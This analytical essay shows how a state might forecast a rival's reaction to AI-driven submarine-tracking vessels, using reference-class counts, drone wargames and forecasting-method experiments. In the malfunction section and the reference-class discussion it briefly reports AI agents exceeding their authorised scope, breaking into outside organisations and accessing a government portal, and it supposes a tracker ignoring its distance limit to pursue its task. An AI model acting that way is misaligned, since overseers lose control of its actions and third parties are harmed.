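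Yarhi-Milo did not set out to test which observers were right. The observers were all from Western democracies, and they were judging long-term aims rather than a reaction to one move. Still, the pattern is a good reason for A's team to include someone who has dealt with B's leaders in person and someone else who knows B's forces. They should write separate estimates before discussing the question, because people tend to defer to whoever has met the other side. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said he had to allow that Carter might understand Brezhnev better, having met him. Leaders also often ignore their own experts' evaluations, as Yarhi-Milo argues in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, so A's analysts should ask the ministers for their impressions of B's president and address those impressions in the estimate.

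Another member should look for circular reasoning. American analysts sometimes used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then used the projections to infer Soviet intentions. A's team could easily do the same by assuming that B is hostile when it estimates how many patrol boats B is building, then treating the estimate as evidence that B is hostile.

If B's government works in a similar way, its naval intelligence will count vessels and sensors, while its president may care more about what A's prime minister told him last month. A would then need to address both concerns, since a friendly conversation won't change the count and a distance limit may do little to reassure a president who feels deceived.

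### Chinese writing on AI and escalation

Outsiders who study China have plenty to read but struggle to tell how much of it matters. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, mostly by people linked to the PLA or the defence industry. The large majority worried that faster operations and machine decision-making could make a conflict spiral out of control. Some expected countries to rush systems into service without proper testing, and thought a malfunction could then start an uncontrolled escalation. Nearly every article that dealt with escalation concluded that AI would make it harder to control, and the writers also feared that a conventional clash could turn nuclear.

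Official Chinese theory is more optimistic and holds that Beijing can control a military crisis and gain from it. PLA guidance from 2013 even describes measured escalation as useful. Bresnick warns that the scholars' articles are not authoritative guidance, and he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach. American planners would expect caution from Beijing if they read only the scholars, but might expect an officer to treat a stray American drone as an opportunity if they read only the official theory.

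Bresnick's longer report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), covers the obstacles that Chinese experts see to military AI. It draws on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, according to his employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The two samples probably largely overlap. If so, the writing predates the recent jump in AI capabilities. A study of obstacles will also tend to find worried authors.

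A newer review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found almost the reverse in more than 100 journal articles and news pieces published between January 2024 and July 2025. Their writers discussed scarce data, AI hallucinations and enemy deception, but paid little attention to escalation. Wang and colleagues cannot say why. PLA researchers may not care about the subject, may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or may leave it to civilians.

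The contrast does not show that Chinese opinion changed. Most of the 16 journals in the newer review are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an engineer writing about radar signals has no reason to discuss crises. Journals outside that sample carry articles closer to the subject. *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (Yuan, 2026) cites one on how military AI changes the balance between offence and defence.

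Two findings from Wang and colleagues would help a planner more than the overall count. Scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology wrote that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" readier to intervene abroad, which suggests that they might see American uncrewed craft as a sign of coming intervention. The PLA also uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or understanding what their superiors want. A planner could not rely on the written rules to predict how such an officer would respond to a drone near a base.

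Other recent sources vary in how much official weight they carry. The Washington Times (2026) reports on a Chinese text about air warfare, which its American translators at a US Air Force think tank described as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The text predicts that AI will direct uncrewed combat systems. This is fairly good evidence of what the PLA wants to build, but weak evidence of how a commander would treat an American drone next month. A commentary on China-US Focus has no official weight but is closer to the scholars' worry. It warns that fast AI-enabled decisions could lead to a loss of control if the two countries lack good crisis communication.

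Language is another obstacle. In January 2025 the PLA's official newspaper published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article by Rong and Hu about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). A partial English translation appeared a year later and contained errors, so a team without Chinese readers would probably have missed the article or misread it.

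Purchasing records avoid some of these problems, because officials write them for suppliers and have less reason to posture. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) refers to a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Such requests could help an analyst judge what the PLA can detect, though a request for a sensor doesn't prove that the sensor works.

The sources suggest that some Chinese defence scholars fear uncontrolled escalation, but they do not establish that China's leaders do. Even if the leaders share this fear, Beijing's reaction would still be uncertain. An official who expects AI systems to misbehave may accept that a drone strayed by mistake, or may want to sink it before it does something worse.

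### Russia and the United States

For Russia, an analyst could start with *Military Thought*, the defence ministry's journal. Russian strategists have worried for years that American precision weapons and missile defences could disarm their country, and some think AI could help find the mobile missiles and submarines that would survive a first strike. Official policy carries more weight than a journal article. The nuclear policy Moscow published in November 2024 allows nuclear use after an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. But the policy was partly a warning over American missiles for Ukraine, and Moscow did not use nuclear weapons after the 2025 attack on its bombers, so an analyst should not treat the policy as a forecast.

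Outsiders can learn much more about the United States, from congressional hearings, budget requests, auditors' reports and published directives. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But it is hard to know whom to believe, since an admiral asking Congress for money has reason to exaggerate a threat. Secret papers might help less than a foreign intelligence service would hope. Someone who had stolen the American intelligence estimates in 1988 would have concluded that Washington still distrusted Gorbachev, when the president no longer did. Wargames are more useful for predicting Washington than for predicting most other governments, because many of the players are Americans with government experience.

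### Evidence about the vessels

A can test its own vessels, so it has less excuse for guessing about them than about B. But planners often settle for a statement that the system works.

Test conditions should resemble those in the strait, including its fishing boats, shallow water and probable jamming, and the tests should last long enough to reveal rare faults. Completing 200 vessel-days of trials without a serious navigation fault would be only slightly reassuring. The chance of that result is 96% if the vessels average one fault in 5,000 vessel-days, the rate assumed earlier, but it is still 67% if they average one in 500. At the worse rate, A should expect about seven faults during the deployment instead of fewer than one.

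A needs to know how often the software reports a submarine that isn't there, as well as how many real ones it finds, which is the figure developers like to report. Forty vessels at sea for 90 days add up to 86,400 hours. At one false alarm every 200 hours, the software would raise 432 false alarms. If one in 50 of these sent a vessel towards the base, B would see about nine such approaches. B knows where its submarines are, so it could tell that the vessels weren't following one.

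A's crewed warships could be near the uncrewed vessels, and their captains need to know whether they may fire to protect one. Planners may overlook this because the uncrewed vessels are unarmed. If a captain can fire without asking permission, a scuffle over one vessel could become a fight between crews. The software also needs limits on following submarines and blocking other ships, and A should know who can change those limits during the deployment.

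A should run a drill to measure recall time, which is the time between the minister's order and the moment the vessels turn round. If recall took an hour and a half, a vessel heading for the base from the 50-kilometre limit at 20 kilometres an hour would cover 30 kilometres before turning round, leaving it only 20 kilometres from the base.

A vessel that loses contact might stop, go home or keep tracking. The choice matters because B may jam the vessels as a mild response, so contact is most likely to fail when B is already nervous. A vessel that kept tracking would then give B a reason to respond more harshly. Going home seems safer, but planners should check that the programmed route doesn't pass the base.

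### Malfunction as a separate branch

Analysts should estimate B's reaction to a malfunction separately from its reaction to the deployment as A planned it. Engineers can estimate how often the vessels will fail, and people who know B can estimate what it would do after each kind of failure. Either group would have to guess about the other's subject if asked for a combined estimate.

Some failures look deliberate. During 2026, leading AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents exceeded their authorised scope, including break-ins at outside organisations during security tests. Those agents were working on computer networks, so the cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for submarine trackers. They are still a reason to include failures in which the software pursues its task competently but ignores a limit, which a navigation test could miss. A tracker ordered to keep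 contact with a submarine might follow it across the 50-kilometre line. Every part of the vessel would be working, and to B this would look like a planned pursuit.

Suppose A's engineers estimate a 2% chance of such a pursuit over the 90 days, and the analysts estimate a 30% chance that B would use force if it happened. Such pursuits would then account for 0.6 of the 9.5 points. Ordinary navigation faults account for about 2.6, and B's reaction to vessels that do what A intended accounts for the remaining 6.3. This breakdown helps A decide what to fix, because advance notice to B mainly reduces the 6.3 points, while better software and faster recall reduce the other 3.2.

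For the malfunction branch, A should find out whether B has accepted an accident as an explanation before, and how reliable B's officers think A's software is. If they think it is excellent, they will be slower to believe that a vessel turned towards the base by mistake, so publicizing how well the trackers work could make an honest explanation less convincing.

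## Finding comparable cases and counting them

Every number behind the 9.5% estimate is a judgement about A or B. A's analysts can check the estimate against how other rivals reacted when a state sent uncrewed craft somewhere they objected to. If those rivals used force half the time, the analysts would need a good reason to think B is so much less likely to do so.

Analysts should decide which cases to include before they look up how each one ended. Comparing cases is of little use if they pick them from memory, because an official who dislikes the plan will remember the American drone that Iran shot down in 2019, while one who likes it will point to the many flights that nobody shot at.

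### Building the reference class

The first step is to list candidate cases. The list should come from records of deployments, such as navy announcements, budget documents and warnings to shipping, because news archives mostly contain deployments that went wrong. Lists of clashes also leave out uneventful deployments. The Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset is useful for coding outcomes because it classifies hostile acts between states by intensity, but it won't include a survey voyage that the rival ignored, since that never became a dispute.

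Next, the analysts write down what makes a case similar to the one in the strait. They might require that a state sent uncrewed craft to watch or track something, that a rival claimed the area or kept important forces there, that the rival could reach the craft, and that the two states were not already fighting. Each condition needs a reason connected to B's choice. The condition that the states were not already fighting excludes Iran's capture of an American uncrewed submarine in September 2026, because a state at war risks little by taking one more piece of enemy equipment.

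"Involves military AI" would be a poor condition for choosing comparable cases. Lonergan compares AI to electricity, which goes into many other things, and expects AI's uses in intelligence, decision support, weapons and cyber operations to raise different problems for deterrence. A class that mixed all these uses would have little relevance to submarine trackers.

The analysts also need to choose a unit to count. Suppose a state flew surveillance drones along a rival's coast for two years, made 300 flights and lost one drone to a rival fighter. That is one clash in 300 flights, in about eight 90-day periods, or in one programme. The forecast for the strait covers 90 days, so the analysts should count 90-day periods, which gives a rate of about one in eight.

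Two people who did not choose the cases then code them independently, using the same four outcomes as the question about the strait. If they disagree about a case, the analysts should give the count both ways. The analysts then repeat the exercise with a different definition of similarity to see how much the answer depends on the definition.

### Four cases to practise on

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines, while an American survey ship was recovering it. The Pentagon said the glider was collecting unclassified ocean data and demanded it back. China said its sailors had removed an unidentified object to protect passing ships. It returned the glider five days after taking it.

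China's taking of the glider would not count as force under A's rule for drifting vessels, since China gave it back. But the Americans were close by and had asked for the glider over the radio, so it was hardly adrift. A coder should probably record a seizure, though another could reasonably record an unarmed counter-move.

Iran's reaction in June 2019 is easier to code. On 20 June, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets but then called them off, saying he had learned that about 150 people might die, which would not be proportionate to shooting down an uncrewed aircraft. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

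The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a broader war. Trump's explanation supports this, although he may also have had other reasons to avoid war. An Iranian commander claimed that his forces chose not to shoot down a nearby American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard. If he was telling the truth, Iran also distinguished between machines and crews. That is more useful to A than Trump's restraint, because it suggests that B might fire on one of the 40 vessels when it would not fire on a destroyer.

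On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the United States, they dumped fuel on it and one hit its propeller, and its operators then brought it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. Washington summoned the Russian ambassador, released video from the drone and continued its surveillance flights. The pilot may not have meant to hit the propeller, but A's question covers acts by B's forces that nobody ordered, so a coder should still record a disabled aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* mentions that Russian pilots also harassed MQ-9s over Syria. The analysts need a rule for repeated incidents between the same states, because ten incidents between the same two air forces are much weaker evidence about B than ten incidents between different pairs of states.

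In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, which led to a parliamentary inquiry. The case doesn't belong in the class for the strait, even though the agent was more capable of choosing its own actions than any of the drones. Australia is an American ally, and no government had sent the agent there to press a claim. If the analysts added ten incidents like this, none involving force, to a class with force in 3 of 20 cases, the rate would fall from 15% to 10% without B becoming any less likely to shoot. The inquiry suggests how an ally may respond to an intrusion by an AI agent, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a rival would do after finding the same agent in a naval network.

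The rival took, shot down or disabled the craft in all three military cases, but a base rate of 100% would be far too high. People remember these deployments because the rival interfered. The United States has sent out many other gliders and drones without interference, and these belong in the count too.

### Three in twenty

Suppose A's analysts find 20 cases that fit their definition, and the rival used force against the uncrewed craft in 3 of them. The base rate is 3/20, or 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. The usual 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were 3%, the rival would use force in three or more of 20 cases only about one time in 40. If it were 38%, three or fewer such cases would be about as unlikely.

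The ministers care about the rise in the chance of any clash. Write *f* for the chance that B uses force against the vessels and keep the 5% background risk independent of it, as before. The rise is then:

1 − (1 − *f*) × 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.95 × *f*

A rate of 15% means a rise of about 14 points, and the interval from 3% to 38% means a rise of between 3 and 36, so the true rise could be above or below the ministers' 20-point limit. If they fear a nuclear clash and use the 2-point limit, even the lowest estimate, 3 points, exceeds it. In that case they should keep the vessels in port unless the analysts can explain why B is much less likely to use force than the rivals in the reference class.

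Even if analysts found no uses of force in 20 comparable cases, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. (This bound leaves a 5% chance of error on one side. The interval for 3 in 20 leaves 2.5% on each side, and by that standard the bound here would be 17%.) A 14% rate would raise the chance of a clash by about 13 points, which is acceptable if the limit is 20 points but far too much if it is 2. To bring the upper bound down to a 2-point rise, the analysts would need about 140 cases without any force, and they are unlikely to find that many.

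These invented counts show what can happen when the analysts change the definition:

| What counts as similar | Cases | Uses of force | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed craft sent to watch a rival, at sea or in the air | 60 | 6 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Uncrewed craft in disputed waters | 20 | 3 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| Uncrewed craft near a base for nuclear forces | 6 | 2 | 33% | 4% to 78% |

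The six cases near nuclear bases are the most like the strait, but one different outcome among them would move the rate to 17% or 50%. The rate from the 60 broader cases is steadier, but those cases are less like the strait. The rise from 10% to 33% may mean that states guard nuclear bases more fiercely, or it may be chance, since the intervals overlap almost completely. The analysts should give the ministers all three rows, because if they report only one, they will be tempted to choose the one that favors the plan.

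The intervals account only for chance variation in a small sample, not for a biased list of cases, coding errors, or 20 cases that are really five disputes counted four times each. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals show, and the analysts should say so when they present the table.

### Wargames about drones

Past cases rarely differ in only one respect. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes two cases from 2015 that come close. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have stayed calm in October because the drone had no crew, but it might also have been angrier in November because it was the second incident.

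Wargames let researchers change one thing at a time. For *Game of Drones* (2019), Lin-Greenberg ran seven games at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented state in a dispute with an invented American ally shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an uncrewed Predator, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

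None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did. Seven games is a very small sample, but if the crew made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three whose crew died is 1 in 35. The discussions also fit the idea that losing a crew made the difference. An officer whose team had lost a crew said "the gloves are off", while players who had lost a drone joked about it and worried that strikes would start a war.

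Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose one of five responses to a similar incident, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was captured or rescued. So the difference doesn't depend entirely on someone having died.

All these participants were on the side that lost the aircraft, so their answers bear on what A would do after B sinks a vessel, but A's analysts are trying to predict whether B will sink one. Lin-Greenberg reports from another game that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. Attacking a drone lets a state show its opposition, impress its own public and perhaps learn about the rival's equipment, at less risk than attacking a crewed aircraft. Leaving the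 crew off A's vessels probably makes B more likely to attack them and an attack less likely to lead to war. The ministers need estimates of both effects, but the experiments measure the second much better.

The restraint also has limits. One team that lost a drone planned to escort later flights with fighters and threatened to use force if the rival attacked again. If A responded to a sinking by sending a destroyer to guard the other 39 vessels, B's next attack could kill sailors. Lin-Greenberg expects states to respond more strongly after repeated losses, and expects a state with a small drone fleet to do so sooner. Before the deployment, A's officials should discuss how many vessels they would accept losing without firing back.

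### A game in which machines chose some of the moves

In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study based on a wargame with many autonomous systems. The game pitted China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future East Asia. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo published an account of the moves, several of which resemble what could happen in the strait.

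In one wargame, the American and Japanese players switched their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous operation during a joint exercise, and China only watched. China later followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew, the first deaths in the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, and the American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

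China's players may have thought it safe to shoot at anti-submarine aircraft with nobody aboard, just as B might think it safe to shoot at A's trackers. But the aircraft's owners went further than Lin-Greenberg's teams, who only protested. The owners already had a reason to attack the submarines, and a blockade was already under way when they lost the aircraft. So A should not expect the loss of a vessel to stay minor if the strait is already in crisis.

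RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that players changed the systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. It also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. RAND called the study exploratory, and because the game had only one storyline, nobody can tell whether a game with only crewed forces would have ended differently. A's analysts can use the study mainly to find chains of events they might otherwise leave out of their estimate.

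### Cyber weapons and the fear of losing nuclear forces

The drone games included nothing like B's possible fear for its submarines. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that comes closer. Its 580 players, about 71% of them American, formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial crisis with an equal rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear missiles, some learned that the rival had such a weapon against them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

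The risk of losing control of their nuclear weapons did not lead the players to use them early, although many scholars expect it to have that effect on states. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the more severe one, where the rival had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those with both the weapon and the weakness, but no team without the cyber weapon did. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% is only about six teams, so the exact figures could easily change in another round of games.

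Many players on the vulnerable teams said the weakness made them more cautious, often because they doubted their own weapons would work. This is modest evidence against the idea that B will panic if A's trackers threaten its submarines, but the comparison is loose. A commander who doubts that a missile will launch has little to gain by ordering the launch. B's missiles would work until A found and sank the submarines carrying them, so B would have more reason to hurry.

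A's ministers should worry more about the confidence of the teams that had the cyber weapon. Among those with no weakness of their own, 45% used the weapon in the milder scenario and 82% in the severe one. If A's ministers believe that their trackers can find B's submarines, they may take risks in a crisis that they would not consider today. An estimate of B's reaction should therefore treat A's later behaviour as uncertain too.

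Many vulnerable teams also worked around the weakness by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch or by handing the decision to an automatic system. One team planned to have commanders retaliate after a successful attack on the command system alone, and to tell the rival about this plan. In the strait, B could respond to the trackers by letting the officer at its base open fire without calling the capital. Observers might see no reaction for weeks, but the change would make a later accident much more dangerous.

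### Whether the results for drones apply to AI

Lin-Greenberg's Predator had a pilot on the ground, so if it turned towards a border, a person had chosen to turn it. A's trackers set much of their own course while they follow a sound, so A's analysts have to decide which of the drone results still apply to the trackers.

His players held back mainly because they had lost a machine and nobody had died. The same would be true of losing a vessel steered by software, so A's likely restraint after a loss should carry over fairly well. B's reaction to the vessels may not carry over, because B reacts partly to what it thinks each manoeuvre means. The American players in the RAND game had this difficulty interpreting a blockade that a machine had proposed.

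RAND compared the make-up of each side's forces and concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. A's vessels will often decide for themselves, and the people closest to them will be the crews of B's submarines. A's ministers may still find RAND's conclusion reassuring because they are risking no sailors.

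Cases with crewed ships can also mislead, because the captain of a survey ship that came too close to a base could answer a radio call and explain. An analyst who adds such cases to the class should ask whether that conversation kept the peace. Breaking Defense describes a game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, set six years in the future, in which the United States and China both sent large uncrewed fleets into the South China Sea. Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine commander who organised it, found that existing safety rules either leave out uncrewed craft or require things they cannot do, such as keeping lookouts on duty. The experts in the game concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed craft even if China refused to.

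The Atlantic Council takes the opposing view, that escalation is driven by effects on the ground and not by AI. It bases this partly on a workshop it held with NATO in Washington, where participants ranked responses to an imagined attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They considered a nuclear explosion meant to disable the drones' electronics highly escalatory and politically unacceptable. So the attackers' use of AI did not push participants towards extreme measures. But a ranking of responses to one AI-enabled attack can't show whether people would have responded differently to the same attack by piloted aircraft.

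The two groups of players did not differ significantly early in the CSIS wargames, which supports the same view, though less than it first appears to. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy with economic pressure. But the rival had AI in both groups, so the games tested whether knowing about the rival's AI changed players' responses, not whether the rival's use of AI did. The games were also so small that the share of players choosing a given response would have to differ by roughly 40 percentage points between the groups to be statistically significant.

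A better test would give players identical incidents and change only the software. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used this kind of design with 107 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. It randomly varied the accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon and the training of its crew, although its main purpose was to compare people with language models. For the strait, officers from countries like B could watch an uncrewed vessel approach a submarine base. Half would be told that an operator was steering it, and half that software had set its course.

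Until somebody runs that experiment, it is sensible for analysts to follow the Atlantic Council's view and code cases by what the craft did and what damage followed. AI can still change how often a craft does something alarming. A's analysts can use the history of drones for the 6.3 points of their estimate that come from vessels behaving as A intended. For the 3.2 points that come from faults and unordered pursuits, they need cases in which a craft of any kind strayed towards something sensitive. In 1983, for example, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had flown off course with 269 people aboard and no hostile purpose.

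## Choosing a forecasting method

A's analysts got a starting rate of 15% by counting past cases, but somebody still has to judge how B differs from the rivals in those cases. A could ask one adviser, hold a wargame or open a betting market, among other methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided expert judgement | What one person knows about B | That person's opinion |
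| Game theory | Each side's options and how it values the results | The choice that serves each side best, given the other's |
| Structured analogies | Past conflicts that experts know, rated for similarity | The outcome of the closest one |
| Simulated interaction | A short description and a role for each player | The decision the players reach |
| Professional wargame | Detailed forces, expert players and umpires | A record of moves and the reasons for them |
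| Red team | A's plan, and people told to think like B or attack the plan | Objections, and sometimes a forecast |
| Forecasting tournament | Many people's probabilities for checkable questions | A combined probability |
| Prediction market | Bets with money or points | A price that works as a probability |

### Tests on eight real conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes a New Zealand power company, Contact Energy, that wanted to predict how its rivals would behave in a new electricity market. Its executives played the rivals' managers in a series of trading simulations, but they behaved so differently from what they had expected that they ignored the result. They then tried game theory, which one manager called "no help at all", and later found that the role-playing had been right.

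One company's experience proves little, so Green tested the methods on conflicts that had already ended. The fullest results are in Green (2005), *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, which covers eight conflicts. Most were disputes over pay or business, and one was a sit-in by Dutch artists who wanted more money from their government. The only conflict between states was in 1975, when Syria began filling the reservoir behind a new dam and reduced the flow of the Euphrates into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border. Forecasters had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water.

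Green changed names and other details so that people could not answer from memory, and discarded answers from anyone who identified the real case. Everyone read the same short description and chose from a list of three to six possible decisions. Someone choosing at random would have been right 28% of the time.

One group of students read the description and picked an answer. The 23 game theorists did the same by email, knowing that Green wanted them to use their expertise. Other students used simulated interaction, in which people play the parties to a conflict and the decision they reach is the forecast. Each student read about one role and adopted it before reading the description, then met the other players and negotiated, usually for less than an hour. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators, and a fifth played a mediator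 who stepped in if the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes.

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports separate tests in which experts, some of whom used analogies, made forecasts for the eight conflicts. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were right.

| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Experts, unaided | Experts, analogies | Role-players |
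|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Sports players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
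| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 32 | 46 | 62 |
| **Number of forecasts** | – | 354 | 101 | 106 | 97 | 105 |

The game theorists did no better than students who had no special knowledge. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), an earlier version, reports 102 forecasts by game theorists and 357 by students, and 32% of the students' forecasts were right. Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about one time in 256. Combining forecasts also helped. The role-players' most common decision was right in seven conflicts, and the game theorists' in three.

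Game theory may not have had a full test. Green found no sign that the experts built formal models, and some may have just used their judgement. But they were free to build models if they thought it would help, and neither those who took longer nor those with more experience were more accurate. An adviser in A who says that "game theory shows" B will back down should therefore at least show the model and explain where its values for B came from.

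### Why playing the parts might help

Officials often try to forecast a rival's decision by imagining themselves in its place. Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this in *Role Thinking* with 27 naval postgraduates and 103 other students, who thought about how each party would see a conflict before forecasting what it would do. Across about 200 forecasts on nine conflicts, the exercise did not improve their accuracy. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

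This suggests that interaction matters more than the point of view. A person thinking alone has to guess what B would say, how A would answer and what B would do next, and can easily get a step wrong. Players don't have to imagine the replies because other players give them. They may also get angry or look for a way to avoid embarrassment, as real negotiators do.

Other research also gives little support to forecasting by imagining the rival's view. ACCA's *A matter of perspective* describes 25 experiments by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, in which 2,816 Americans and Israelis predicted other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. Taking the other person's perspective never made them more accurate and seemed to make them less so. Predicting a stranger's preferences is very different from predicting a naval command's orders, but A's analysts shouldn't assume that an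 hour of trying to think like B will improve their forecast.

### Using analogies with rules

Officials also reach for analogies, and usually stop at the first one that supports their opinion. The procedure in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* is meant to prevent this:

1. An organiser writes a short, accurate description of the conflict, with advice from unbiased people or from people with opposite biases.
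2. The organiser recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know similar cases.
3. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible.
4. Each expert notes similarities and differences, rates every case from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present conflict.
5. The organiser applies a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

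The rule matters because the experts did not always follow their own evidence. In 22 instances, an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies that expert had just listed. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Experts who thought of at least two cases did better and got 56% of their forecasts right. Those who also had direct experience of the closest case got 60% right, but that figure rests on only 23 forecasts. Years of work in conflict management did not help, so A should choose people for the cases they know rather than their seniority.

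A's analysts already have 20 cases that they chose by fixed rules. Experts' analogies are less systematic, but an expert may know details that are not in any dataset, such as why a patrol captain held fire. As with the count, the experts should rate similarity before anyone discusses how the cases ended.

Confidence was a poor guide to which expert to believe. In Green and Armstrong's *The Ombudsman* (2007), experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%. The gap comes from the same eight conflicts and may be partly due to chance, but it is still a reason for A's ministers not to settle a disagreement by backing the adviser who sounds most confident.

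### How far to trust the tests

The average of 62% covers mostly pay and business disputes. In the one conflict between states, role-players got 9 of 10 forecasts right, experts using analogies got 11 of 12, and game theorists got 6 of 8. These samples are too small to rank the methods. Syria released the water in that conflict, so the tests include no case in which a state used force and can't show that role-players would have predicted an attack.

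Descriptions written by someone who already knows the outcome may hint at it, but hints alone probably don't explain the role-players' success, because the students who used unaided judgement read the same descriptions and did little better than chance. The lists of answers are a bigger concern, because in six of the eight conflicts the researchers wrote the list after the conflict was over. In 1950 American analysts left out what China actually did, and no method that picks from a list can correct such an omission.

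The researchers also had a stake in the result. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) reviewed Green's first study favourably, and most of that study's role-playing data came from Armstrong's own earlier work. He had expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he got the journal editor's permission to promise Green that it would be accepted if he answered reasonable concerns. Armstrong argued that the design favoured the game theorists, who were volunteers with a reason to do well. He also wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the tests.

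Armstrong and Green later dropped one case in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players by 84% to 76%. The case was about a drug company's board, and nobody played the people who took the drug, so the parties did not interact. That is a fair reason to drop it, but Armstrong gave it after seeing the result. Even with the case included, the role-players led by 64% to 37% in the first study.

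The evidence for simulated interaction still comes almost entirely from Green, Armstrong and their collaborators. Other researchers have since tried using analogies to forecast whether very large projects will succeed, which is a different task from predicting a rival's reaction. Since 2020, researchers seem to have put more effort into simulating leaders with AI than into repeating the tests with people.

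For A, the most serious limitation is that the tests counted right answers and did not score probabilities. The ministers need to know whether the chance of a clash with the vessels in the strait is nearer 14% or above their limit of 25%. "No clash" is the most likely outcome in both cases, so a method that only picks the most likely outcome would give the same answer for both.

The share of groups that choose force could help a little. But even if ten groups play out the deployment and each is exactly as likely to choose force as B, there is a 22% chance that none will choose it when B's true chance of using force is 14%, and a 6% chance when it is 25%. Nobody has shown that students playing B would choose force as often as B's officers would.

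An outcome that only a minority of role-playing groups reach can still be a useful warning. Armstrong describes a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that they would cancel their contract, and role-playing gave 42%. They did cancel it. Agreement was the more likely outcome under both methods, but the 42% forecast would have given more reason to prepare for a break.

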